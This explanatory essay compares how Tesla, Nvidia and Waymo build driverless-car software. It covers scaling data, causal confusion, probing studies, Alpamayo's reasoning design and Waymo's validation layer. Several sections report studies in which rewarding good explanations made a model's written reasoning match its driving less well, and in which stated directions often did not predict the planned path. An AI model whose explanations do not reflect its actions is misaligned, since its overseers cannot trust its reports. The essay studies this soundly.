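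Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from it about learning from video. First, the results fitted a curve in which the error levels off above zero better than they fitted a pure power law. The remaining error may come partly from people's unpredictability and partly from the limited data and the sparse description of each scene. Second, the models never received video. Waymo's perception system had already located the road users and reduced each to a box with a position, heading and speed, so the input did not include a road worker's wave. The results therefore support learned prediction and planning, but leave open whether a model can learn to understand a scene from pixels.

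Nvidia's networks did learn from camera images, and their results are less encouraging. Naumann and colleagues estimated that after 8,192 hours of driving, cutting the open-loop error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and cutting it by 5% would take about 273,000. A larger network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours. In simulation, though, the cars left the road after about a kilometre on average, and neither more data nor a larger planning component changed that. The simulation test used two highway scenes with very little traffic.

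The likely reason is that small errors build up. A network that drifts slightly towards the edge of its lane receives a view that is rare in recordings of good drivers, responds a little worse, and drifts further. Elluswamy similarly warns that open-loop results can look "amazing" and still not carry over to the car. Nvidia's networks were small and had no memory of earlier frames, so their plateau doesn't mean that Tesla's will plateau too. But it does show that collecting more recordings is not enough by itself, which is why Tesla also needs simulators and reinforcement learning.

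The Li Auto study supports Tesla's search for rare cases. Zheng and colleagues added examples of two manoeuvres that their network handled badly, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Doubling the number of examples reduced the path error in those manoeuvres by 10% to 17%, and quadrupling it reduced the error by 23% to 33%. A few hundred or a few thousand recordings could be enough for such improvements. Adding examples works well for rare situations that recur somewhere in a large fleet. For something that has happened only once, the network has to rely on what it learned from other situations.

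### Right actions for the wrong reasons

A network that imitates drivers can learn to act on signals that coincide with a driver's actions but don't cause them, a problem known as causal confusion. In a classic example, retold in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the network's input includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually continues from one moment to the next, so "brake when the light is on" matches the recordings very well. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a network relying only on this rule would not start braking. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related failure in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

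Elluswamy accepts that a network taking in two billion tokens might learn to brake because tree branches are shaking. His main answer is the size and variety of Tesla's data. Variety matters more than size here. If drivers brake more in storms, when branches also shake, ten times as many storm recordings will preserve the false link. Recordings of windy days on clear roads would weaken it. With its large fleet, Tesla can find such recordings, but only if somebody suspects the problem or the network's mistakes reveal it.

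Changes to the training help too. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several, including randomly hiding the car's own past motion from the network, and reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a car that stays stopped earns no reward because it makes no progress. But in November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still called the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning", because no fix for one form of it had been shown to work on another.

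Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for this kind of weakness inside trained networks. They used probes, simple classifiers that test whether a particular fact, such as where a nearby car will be in two seconds, can be read from a network's internal numbers. More training data made the networks better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles. But before a collision, the signal for the area close to the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier, the networks left the road more often. Larger training sets reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

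This is almost the opposite of the spinning-car clip, where the network reacted early. The study's networks were far smaller than a commercial one and received vehicle positions instead of video, so Tesla's may well do better. But the study shows that a network can drive well on average and still anticipate poorly, and it illustrates a way to check for this.

### Tracing failures and choosing clips

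When a single network makes a mistake, engineers cannot point to the stage that failed, which is one of Waymo's criticisms of the approach. Tesla replies that engineers can inspect the network through its side outputs. If the car parks too close to a white car, for example, they can check whether the 3D reconstruction put the white car in the wrong place. Elluswamy goes further and says that these outputs allow "guarantees" about performance in rare situations.

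A side output shows that the network holds certain information, but the steering may not depend on that information. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark in which driving models that answered questions about causes more accurately were no better at predicting the right path. A correct explanation can therefore have little to do with how the car drives.

Engineers can test whether a network uses its internal information to plan by changing that information and seeing whether the plan changes. In 181 cases across three models, Jeon and colleagues altered a network's internal prediction of where another vehicle would go, and the planned path changed in 113 cases (62%). Predictions about other vehicles often influenced the plan, but not reliably enough to treat a correct prediction as proof that the plan was safe.

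A simpler problem is that the clips were selected. "I showed a lot of success cases", Elluswamy admitted at the end of his June talk. A clip shows that the network can do something at least once, which is useful evidence when the behaviour is as unusual as braking for a car that is sliding away. But clips don't give a success rate, because ten good ones could come from ten encounters or from ten thousand. Tesla's fleet-wide crash figures are broader evidence, but they mix rare scenes with a great deal of ordinary driving. Tesla could use the triggers that find spinning cars for training to count them as well, and publish how often the software braked in time and how often it braked hard unnecessarily.

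### Whether the network still needs to reason

The network behind the spinning-car clip reasons in a narrow sense, because it uses what it has learned about moving vehicles to act before the danger is obvious. It could have learned this entirely from driving data, since skids and crashes happen every day somewhere in a large fleet. A network could also learn about puddles this way and, to a lesser extent, about chickens.

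Road closures fit this account less well. In his February talk, Elluswamy describes the network using words and pointing to work through a closure, and concluding from a detour sign that it must turn left. A network could learn what common detour signs look like from drivers who obeyed them. But it needs some command of language to follow an unfamiliar written instruction, and driving video is a poor way to learn language.

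Tesla seems to have accepted this in practice. In October 2025, Elluswamy said that the car shouldn't need explicit reasoning to drive in real time, but that the network could "think longer" when needed. He wrote on X that month that a smaller version of the reasoning model was already running in version 14 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised system. In June 2026, Tesla was still demonstrating version 14.2 as its latest, and described its approach as "end-to-end pixels-to-actuation" (Tesla, 2026). Tesla thus holds that one network can both reason in words and drive.

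Writing out a chain of thought takes time that a moving car may not have. In February Elluswamy offered two ways around this. The network can reason explicitly during training but not while driving, or engineers can distil a reasoning model's knowledge into the driving network beforehand. Hegde et al. (2025) provide evidence that distillation works in *Distilling Multi-Modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a camera-based planner jointly with a language model that the car didn't need while driving. The planner's path error fell by 37% overall and 44% in rare scenarios.

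Distillation keeps the single network but weakens the claim that driving video is enough. A language model learns most of what it knows from text and images unrelated to driving, so a network that absorbs this knowledge has not learned from driving video alone. Tesla may be right that one network can do the whole job, but if its network depends on a language model's knowledge, even only during training, its success would support the case for general-purpose reasoning.

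## The case that the car needs general-purpose reasoning, and how reasoning models perform

Imitating drivers works best in situations that drivers have met many times. The case for general-purpose reasoning is about rare situations, and it has three premises.

1. However far a fleet drives, it will keep meeting kinds of scene that are new to it.
2. Handling some of these scenes correctly takes knowledge that recordings of driving do not contain.
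3. A car with nobody ready to take over must handle them correctly all the same.

If all three are true, the car needs knowledge from outside driving and the ability to apply it to scenes it has never encountered.

Ivanovic (2024), in *Revolutionizing AV Development with Foundation Models*, a set of seminar slides from Nvidia's research group, argued for general-purpose reasoning by comparing two kinds of experience. A fleet can collect many lifetimes of driving data, but the data is expensive and "still incomplete". A human driver also has a lifetime of "interacting with the world beyond driving". In one example, a language model recommends slowing down for horses on the road and passing them cautiously to avoid startling them. A network could learn to slow down for horses by copying drivers, but people mostly learn outside driving that large animals are easily startled, and they would apply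 that knowledge to an animal they had never seen on a road, such as a llama.

Nvidia put the point more strongly when it launched its Alpamayo driving models in January 2026. It said that rare cases require models that "can safely reason about cause and effect", according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*. Elon Musk made a similar point on Twitter in July 2021, although he rejects lidar and his company trains on driving video. He wrote that generalised self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI".

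The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also worries about rare scenes but doubts the usual remedy. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road, and blamed the failure on how much the scene differed from the training data. Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, whereas Nvidia expects networks trained on broader data to supply the missing knowledge.

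Few people dispute that driverless cars will keep meeting new scenes, though it matters a great deal how often they do. People mostly disagree about whether driving data lacks the knowledge needed to handle those scenes. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that networks trained on millions of hours of driving have responded well to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd behaviour by pedestrians, although nobody programmed those responses. But a large fleet meets such scenes often, so these successes are weak evidence about scenes that no car has met before. A car that notices it needs help can also stop safely and ask a remote person for advice, so it doesn't have to know how to handle every scene itself.

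People who accept the argument also differ in how much they claim:

- Broad pretraining: the network should learn from text and images about the world at large before it learns to drive. It need not put anything into words on the road.
- Explicit reasoning: the car should work out intermediate conclusions while driving, usually in words, before it chooses a path.
- Human-level understanding: the car must grasp any scene about as well as a person would.

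Nvidia's public language suggests the most ambitious claim. NVIDIA (2026) promised vehicles that act with "humanlike judgment", and *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development* quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that with Alpamayo, cars begin to "safely reason, not just drive". The system Nvidia has built combines broad pretraining with explicit reasoning, and the experiments provide evidence only about those two features.

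### From camera frames to a sentence to a path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model that also outputs driving actions or a path. Waymo's research model EMMA, which Hwang and colleagues described in 2024, was an early, similar model. It built on Google's Gemini language model, took in camera images, and represented everything else, including the planned path, as text. Its planning improved by 6.7% when it wrote out its reasoning first. But it could handle only a few frames at a time, and it needed too much computation to run easily in a car.

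Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) documents a later design in detail:

1. Two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, supply images from the last two seconds. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 16 × 10 = 160 tokens, each summarising a block of 28 by 28 pixels.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason reads these tokens together with the car's recent motion and, optionally, a route instruction.
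3. It writes about 40 tokens of reasoning, for instance that the car is passing through a construction area and is nudging right to avoid the barriers.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the language model's internal numbers for both the scene and the text. It outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second.
5. Software converts the pairs into positions. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the next ten pairs specify an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared, it slows to 8 metres per second and covers 9 metres.

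The action expert begins with 64 pairs of random numbers and refines them in a few steps, a method called flow matching:

a(t + δ) = a(t) + δ · v(a(t), scene, text)

Here a is the whole list of pairs, and t runs from 0, when the list is pure noise, to 1, when it is a finished path. The network has learned v, the direction in which to move the numbers, by training on mixtures of noise and a human driver's real path to point from the noise towards the path. With a step size δ of 0.2, generating a path takes five steps. Different starting noise can lead to different paths, which helps when a car could pass an obstacle on either side, because a network that averaged the two options would drive into the obstacle.

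Because the text is an input to v, it can influence the path. Whether it does depends on what the network has learned.

### Where the reasons come from

Recordings show what a driver did but not why, so a person or program has to add the reasons afterwards. Many earlier datasets did this badly. Some labels used vague phrases such as "be cautious" without naming an action, and others listed sunny weather as a cause. Some included reasons the driver could not have known at the time, because the labeler had watched the whole clip.

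Nvidia's researchers set stricter rules for the 700,000 video segments in *Alpamayo-R1*. They chose clips that contained a clear decision and, for most sudden events, marked a moment about half a second before the car responded. The labeller first used only the two seconds before that moment to list whatever could have influenced the decision, such as a stopped truck, and then used the following six seconds to identify what the driver did. The labeller picked at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list, with entries such as "yield" and "in-lane nudge", and wrote a short explanation linking the cause to the decision.

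A vision-language model such as GPT-5 writes most of the labels, and the researchers aim for people to write or verify about a tenth. GPT-5 also graded the results by answering true-or-false questions about each label, and its evaluations agreed with human ones 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

Even a good label is a guess about the driver's reasons. The label may be "stopped truck" when the driver was watching a cyclist beside it. GPT-5 writes most of the labels, so training on them also gives the model some knowledge from outside driving, whether or not the model reasons while driving.

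### Rewarding agreement between words and driving

Training on labelled examples teaches a model to produce plausible reasons and plausible paths, but the two don't always match. In one of Nvidia's examples, the written plan was to stop at a junction and then accelerate, but the path had the car stop halfway and never move off.

The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the first, a large reasoning model graded how well the text matched the label, from 0 to 5. For the second, a simple program translated the path into actions such as "gentle decelerate" and awarded 1 if they matched the text and 0 if they didn't. The third discouraged collisions and other dangerous or implausible movement. *Alpamayo-R1* reports how adding these rewards affected a small model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

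| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Text matches path (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only good explanations, the explanations improved but matched the driving less well. A model can evidently learn to produce better explanations without driving accordingly. Rewarding agreement between the two fixed this and also reduced the path error by 9%. But the model was trained to improve agreement, so the rise in that score to 0.85 needs confirmation from a different kind of test.

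### The time a sentence takes

On a workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to go from images to a path, 70 of which it spends generating its reasoning as text. In those 70 milliseconds, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels about one metre. A short sentence therefore adds little delay, but generating a 400-token chain of thought at the same rate would take 0.7 seconds, in which the car would travel more than ten metres.

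Generating the path token by token was also slow, taking 222 milliseconds compared with less than 9 for the action expert. This is one reason newer models no longer write out paths as EMMA did.

Nvidia has since split the work between a large model and a small one. The large one, Alpamayo 2 Super, uses a 32-billion-parameter language model and cameras covering all sides of the car. Nvidia released its weights in August 2026, according to the company's *LLM Info*. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends using the model mainly as a teacher that labels data and trains smaller models.

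The newest small model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters and runs on a computer designed for cars. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a path, according to Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). That is longer than the 100 milliseconds that Nvidia's earlier paper treated as the usual limit, but still much quicker than a human reaction. To save time, the model writes out its reasoning only when it needs to. This makes sense for routine driving, but the model has to recognise that a scene is unusual before it starts to reason about it, so it may never reason about a strange scene that it mistakes for an ordinary one.

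*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, treats text as only one form reasoning can take. A model could also reason with visual and spatial representations, or with internal predictions not expressed in words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun would go further and base models on learned predictions of the world instead of language.

### Driving with and without reasoning

The most direct test of explicit reasoning compares otherwise similar models with and without it. In *Alpamayo-R1*, Nvidia's researchers fine-tuned a small model in three ways on the same clips. One version learned only paths, another also learned simple action labels such as "steer left", and the third learned the full explanations. Each version proposed six paths for the next six seconds, and its score was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six.

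| Scenes | Paths only | With action labels | With reasoning | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m | 4.8% |
| Difficult | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m | 12.7% |

Supporters of reasoning would predict the larger gain in difficult scenes. But slightly more than half of that gain already appeared with the action labels, which don't describe causes, so naming a manoeuvre before planning the details seems to help by itself. The score is also lenient, because it gives full credit if any one of the six paths is good, while a car has to choose one.

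The researchers then let the paths-only and reasoning versions drive in 75 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, chosen for their dense traffic. The reasoning version left the road in 11% of the scenes (about 8), compared with 17% (about 13) for the paths-only version. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3% of scenes, a difference of one scene, which is well within the margin of error. The average distance between close encounters that were the car's fault hardly changed, at 0.86 kilometres without reasoning and 0.87 with it.

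The clearest benefit was therefore in staying on the road, which takes little knowledge of the world. This benefit could come from the extra information in the labels rather than from reasoning about the scene. The other vehicles in the simulation followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test could not measure how well the car negotiated with them. Nvidia also used the model to drive a real car through city streets and reported no human interventions, but did not say how far it drove.

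Waymo's 2025 end-to-end driving dataset comes closer to testing the argument about rare scenes. It contains about 4,000 short recordings of situations that each make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Human raters score several possible paths for each situation, so a model can do well without copying what the driver did. A reasoning model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 challenge, which *Alpamayo-R1* cites as evidence that reasoning helps in rare situations. The win is some evidence of this, but the competing models also differed in training data and design, so the ranking doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

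A newer result points the other way. In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI released a driving network with 68 million parameters and no language model. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the network did better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, Nvidia's own simulator. The Alpamayo models have about 10 billion parameters, almost 150 times as many. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving, while KE:SAI used about 1,800 hours of public recordings and trained its network in less than a day.

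KE:SAI's main idea was to prevent shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own speed. Points along the planned route allow another shortcut, because a network can learn to steer toward them even when they lie off the road. KE:SAI withheld both the speed and the route points until the network had learned to interpret images. It then added three route points but hid each one 91% of the time, so the network had no route points in about 75% of the examples (0.91³).

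The comparison is not entirely even, because KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of scenes prepared for AlpaSim, and its results do not cover the Alpamayo 2 models. But if a small network without language can outperform reasoning models in a simulator built to test them, ordinary driving skill still matters more there than knowledge of the world. The simulator may also contain few scenes that require such knowledge.

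### Answering from the image or from habit

A model can give a sensible answer about a road scene without using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a benchmark called DriveBench, which has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and behaviour. The models answered under 17 conditions, including clear images, damaged images and no image.

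Models often gave plausible answers even when the image could not have supported them. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) explains that in one popular set of questions, the correct answer about the car's behaviour was "Going Straight" about 78.6% of the time. A model that always gave this answer would get that score without using the image.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a related shortcut in planning. Driving models often receive information as text alongside the images, and the study's models relied heavily on it. When the researchers falsified this text, the much larger GPT-4o still described the scene correctly but planned a path that followed the false information. GPT-4o and the models in DriveBench are well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The tests are still useful because any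 newer model could rely on the same shortcuts.

More recent models do better in one respect, since there is good evidence that they take their stated reasons from the camera image. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects that a model had given as its reason for acting, such as a stopped truck, along with shadows and reflections. They then ran the model again on the edited images. Across hundreds of edited cases from three models, the new explanations no longer cited the missing object. This doesn't rule out invented objects altogether, and Nvidia lists them as a known weakness of models trained only on labelled examples.

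It is easier to identify what is in a scene than to judge what matters for driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and another car parked at the side. The light affects the car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences, including whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

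Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones, most of them with around 8 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 45.8%. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%. Alpamayo-1.5, which Nvidia built on Cosmos-Reason-2, scored only 36.9%. Some of that drop may be due to formatting, because the benchmark counted any answer it could not parse as wrong.

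The drop is still a problem for the argument, because broad knowledge is the reason for starting with a language model, and the car benefits less if the model loses some of that knowledge when it is trained to drive. But a large drop is avoidable. OpenREAD, another driving model, scored only 2.3 percentage points below the general-purpose model it came from. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to rewards. Models lost the most when training tied their reasoning to familiar paths, and the least when it graded their answers separately. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only four such pairs of models, but it suggests that rewards that make a model's stated reasoning match its driving can also narrow its general knowledge.

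The general-purpose models, by contrast, answered questions well but were often poor at judging where the car should go. InternVL-3.5 answered 62.9% of the questions correctly, but its paths were off from the human driver's by an average of 7.71 metres over three seconds. The driving model UniDrive-VLA answered 54.9% correctly, and its paths were off by 0.68 metres. Across all 13 models, question score and path error had a correlation of only −0.1.

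The models in these tests are limited to sizes that a car's computer can run, so larger models might do better. To build the benchmark, Chembu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, map the causes in each scene. Human reviewers corrected 46% of its maps, most often because it had treated an irrelevant object as a cause. This suggests the task is hard, but stronger models have come out since, so the result may not reflect what the best models can do now.

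### Whether the stated reason steers the car

If explicit reasoning helps a car drive, changing the reasoning should change the driving. Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing a model's written reasoning before the model chose its path, while leaving the images unchanged. For example, if the model had written that it would nudge left around a truck on the right, they might change this to nudging right around a truck on the left. They also tried deleting the text. Because any change of wording can slightly alter a network's output, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

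| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

The figures are average movements over the whole path. AutoVLA's path moved more when its text was removed than when it was given contradictory text, so the model seems to depend on having some text and much less on the text's content. A fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly on another set of scenes.

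Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its text. Changing the decision in the text moved the end of the car's path by about 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. The effect on the whole path was only about 19% of the effect of losing the cameras. A weak response can be good, because a car should not swerve into a truck it can see just because of a sentence. But if the images can override the text, the text is not a reliable explanation of what the car does.

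The 0.01 metres is the most informative figure, because deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning altogether moved the path no more than rewording it did. Wrong text can push the car off course, but when the text is right, the network seems to reach nearly the same plan from the images and the car's motion alone. Any benefit this model gets from reasoning must then come mostly from what it learned in training rather than from writing out its reasons while driving.

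Reinforcement learning strengthened the link between a model's text and the path it plans. The released Alpamayo-R1 has the same design as Alpamayo-1.5 but was trained only on labelled examples. When Manalu and colleagues replaced its stated decision with one from another scene, its path moved by 0.07 metres, compared with 0.48 metres for Alpamayo-1.5. This supports Nvidia's own finding that rewards can make a model's actions match its text more closely.

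They also found that in 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction was left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71, about what a coin toss would achieve. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. Some of Alpamayo's 84 mismatches may be harmless, because the test looked only at where the path ended. A car that nudges left around an obstacle and returns to its lane can finish almost where it would have been anyway, and if the road bends right, it will finish on the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, so its statements probably concerned turns, which are easier to check. The Alpamayo result still shows that nobody can infer the car's path from its stated direction.

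Chembu and colleagues also gave models contradictory reasons, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. They tried this on only one scene, so the larger experiment is stronger evidence. Neither group tested Alpamayo 2. Nvidia now uses a separate model, AlpaJudge, to grade and reward reasoning during training. That may well improve the explanations, but the earlier experiment with rewards showed that the car's driving can follow its explanations less closely even as the explanations improve.

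### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

Nvidia's experiments allow a rough comparison between written reasoning and other ways of improving the same family of models. The figures below come from *Alpamayo-R1*, except the last, which Nvidia published for Alpamayo 2 Edge.

| Change | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add reasoning, ordinary scenes | Path error | 4.8% lower |
| Add reasoning, difficult scenes | Path error | 12.7% lower |
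| Enlarge the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Path error | 11% lower |
| Train on 2 million clips instead of 100,000 | Path error | 14% lower |
| Add reasoning | Distance between at-fault close encounters | 0.86 to 0.87 km |
| Use the action expert instead of writing the path as tokens | Distance between at-fault close encounters | 0.59 to 1.27 km |
| Add closed-loop reinforcement learning | Driving performance in simulation | 48.9% better |

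The tests used different scenes and baselines, so small differences between the rows mean little. In ordinary driving, adding reasoning helped less than using a model 14 times as large or 20 times as much data. The benefit of adding more data was also shrinking, since 500,000 clips had already cut the error by 13.4%. In difficult scenes, reasoning brought a gain about as large as those two, without a larger model. But the biggest improvements in simulated driving came from a better way of producing the path and from practice in a simulator, neither of which depends on language.

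So reasoning probably accounts for a modest part of the progress, and for more of it in difficult scenes. About half of reasoning's contribution may come from naming a manoeuvre rather than from understanding its cause. The evidence for explicit reasoning on the road is weaker still, because Alpamayo-1.5 plans almost the same path when its text is removed. The distillation experiment by Hegde and colleagues gives better support for broad pretraining, and its gains did not depend on running a language model in the car. However, KE:SAI's small network shows that a car can do well in current tests without any language model.

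None of these comparisons shows whether the car needs outside knowledge in the scenes the argument concerns. Nvidia chose its difficult simulated scenes for their dense traffic, where the car mostly has to notice other road users and give way. A better benchmark would have many scenes, such as ones with frightened horses or a handwritten detour sign, that each require knowledge a network could not have learned from driving.

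## The case for extra sensors, maps, independent checks and remote human help

Waymo argues that neither cameras alone nor a reasoning model alone is safe enough to drive with nobody ready to take over. It relies on several layers of protection within a limited domain. Its cars carry three kinds of sensor and a detailed map. A language-trained model helps with unusual scenes, separate software checks every planned path, and people can advise the car remotely. In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars in six American cities.

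Waymo described the design in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, and defended it in August 2026 in its ten lessons from 200 million driverless miles. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the software in the cars, said Waymo published the lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo, because of its head start.

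### Inside Waymo's system

Most of the work falls to what Waymo calls its Foundation Model, which has a fast part and a slow part. A path for the car comes about in four steps:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are learned numbers that can carry details no engineer has named. This is the fast part, which the car uses for quick reactions.
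2. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving, interprets the camera images. This is the slow part, and it supplies what Waymo calls semantic "hints".
3. The World Decoder takes in both outputs. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a map of the road and proposes paths for the car.
4. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

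In the classic chain, the planner could use only the categories that perception passed on. Adding embeddings gives the planner more to work with, while the list of objects gives the validation layer something definite to check. Waymo also trains the parts together, so an error in the final path can lead to adjustments in the encoder. The full model is too large for a car's computer, so Waymo distils it into smaller models.

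Waymo says that vision-language models reason well but are "too slow for real-time control" and, by themselves, too poor at judging where things are in space. The complaint about speed is getting weaker, since Nvidia's smallest Alpamayo 2 model can turn images into a path in under 200 milliseconds on a car's computer. Results from CausalDriveBench fit the complaint about spatial judgement, since a general-purpose model answered most questions correctly but planned paths that were several metres off. Mathews (2025) reports in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that EMMA, Waymo's own research model, had the further drawback of using neither lidar nor radar.

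The detailed map gives the car a prior, meaning information it has before its sensors detect anything. If glare hides a lane line, the car can still use the map to locate the lane. Waymo says this lets the car's computer focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A map is harmful if the car relies on it over its sensors after a road has changed. Waymo therefore treats the map as one more input and keeps updating it. This is its answer to Karpathy's objection that nobody can keep such maps current at scale. But Waymo has to map a city before it can offer rides there.

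Waymo says its 200 million miles show that cameras alone are not enough. Those miles are evidence that cars with three kinds of sensor can work, but Waymo has no camera-only fleet to compare them with, so they don't show that cameras alone would fail. Thirumalai offered more direct evidence when he told Axios that the models had far better visibility with all three sensors than with one or more removed, though he gave no figures. At a conference in August 2025, he also showed videos in which lidar picked up people about to enter the road when the cameras had not, including a woman about to step out from behind a stopped bus. Like Tesla's clips, these videos are individual examples and don't show how often such cases occur.

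### A burning vehicle and a police officer

Waymo illustrates the need for the slow part with a burning vehicle on the road ahead and clear lanes past it. The sensor fusion encoder would detect a stationary vehicle and enough free space to get by, and from that information alone, driving past is a good plan. The vision-language model has learned from text and images what fire is, so it can signal that the car should keep away. The decoder can then propose another route or a U-turn, and the validation layer can check that the U-turn doesn't cross the path of an oncoming car.

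The slow part has enough time to respond to a fire because the flames are visible from far away. At 15 metres per second, a car that sees them from 150 metres away has ten seconds before it reaches them. Even if the slow part took two of those seconds, the car would still have 120 metres in which to stop. A two-second delay would be too long if a child ran out from between parked cars, so then the car depends on the fast part.

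The police officer directing traffic by hand is a harder case. The encoder can locate the officer, the damaged cars and the free lane precisely, but it also detects a red light. The vision-language model has to infer that the officer's signals override the light and that the wave is meant for this car, not the van opposite. Even if it interprets the signals correctly, its output may be vague about exactly where the officer wants the car to go, so the decoder has to combine that output with the encoder's measurements.

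Waymo presents both scenes as ones its model can help with, but neither post gives a success rate. San Francisco's experience suggests that driverless cars still have trouble with gestures. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what firefighters do when a driverless car is in their way. They may try hand signals first. If those fail, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, the firefighters may have to move it themselves.

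### What a check on the path can catch

Waymo's validation layer is meant to address the worry that nobody can see why a large network chose a path. Engineers don't need to know the reason if a separate system can reliably block dangerous choices. Such a system can, for example, enforce a minimum following distance like the one RSS calculates.

But this kind of check can't replace understanding the scene. The path past the burning vehicle hits nothing and breaks no law, so it would pass the check. At the junction with the police officer, a correct path goes through a red light, so a layer that applied traffic law literally would block it. Waymo says the layer uses "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" as well as hard limits, perhaps for cases like this one. The more the layer has to interpret a scene, though, the more it can make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

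How much the layer adds also depends on how independent it is of the decoder. Suppose the decoder proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 miles and the layer blocks 99 out of 100 of them. A dangerous path would then get through about once in a million miles. But if one in ten dangerous paths came from an object that neither system detected, the layer could not block those, and one would get through about once in 100,000 miles. In the December 2025 design, the decoder supplies signals for the validation, so the two systems probably share at least some blind spots. Using three kinds of sensor reduces this problem because they are less likely to all miss the same object.

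### The "false summit"

Waymo's tenth lesson is that upgraded driver assistance is a "false summit", because a supervising driver can hide the system's weaknesses. Suppose a car hesitates at a four-way stop and the driver taps the accelerator. The trip goes smoothly, and nobody learns that the car would have sat there for two minutes. Waymo thinks simulation can hide such weaknesses in the same way.

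Tesla seems not to have replied to the remark directly. Lambert writes that its supporters would say its software is close to generalising to any road, and that Tesla would then quickly overtake Waymo. Lambert sees no clear evidence of this yet. Tesla's better answer is that it began removing the safety monitors from its Austin cars in January 2026, so software that grew out of driver assistance now drives some cars with nobody supervising.

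Waymo's own history also counts against a strict reading of the lesson. The company says it relied heavily on recordings of human driving before its driverless miles far exceeded them, so human-driven miles are evidently a useful start. Waymo's claim is more convincing when applied to testing, because a company can't find out how its cars behave without a driver until it runs them that way.

### Advice from a distance

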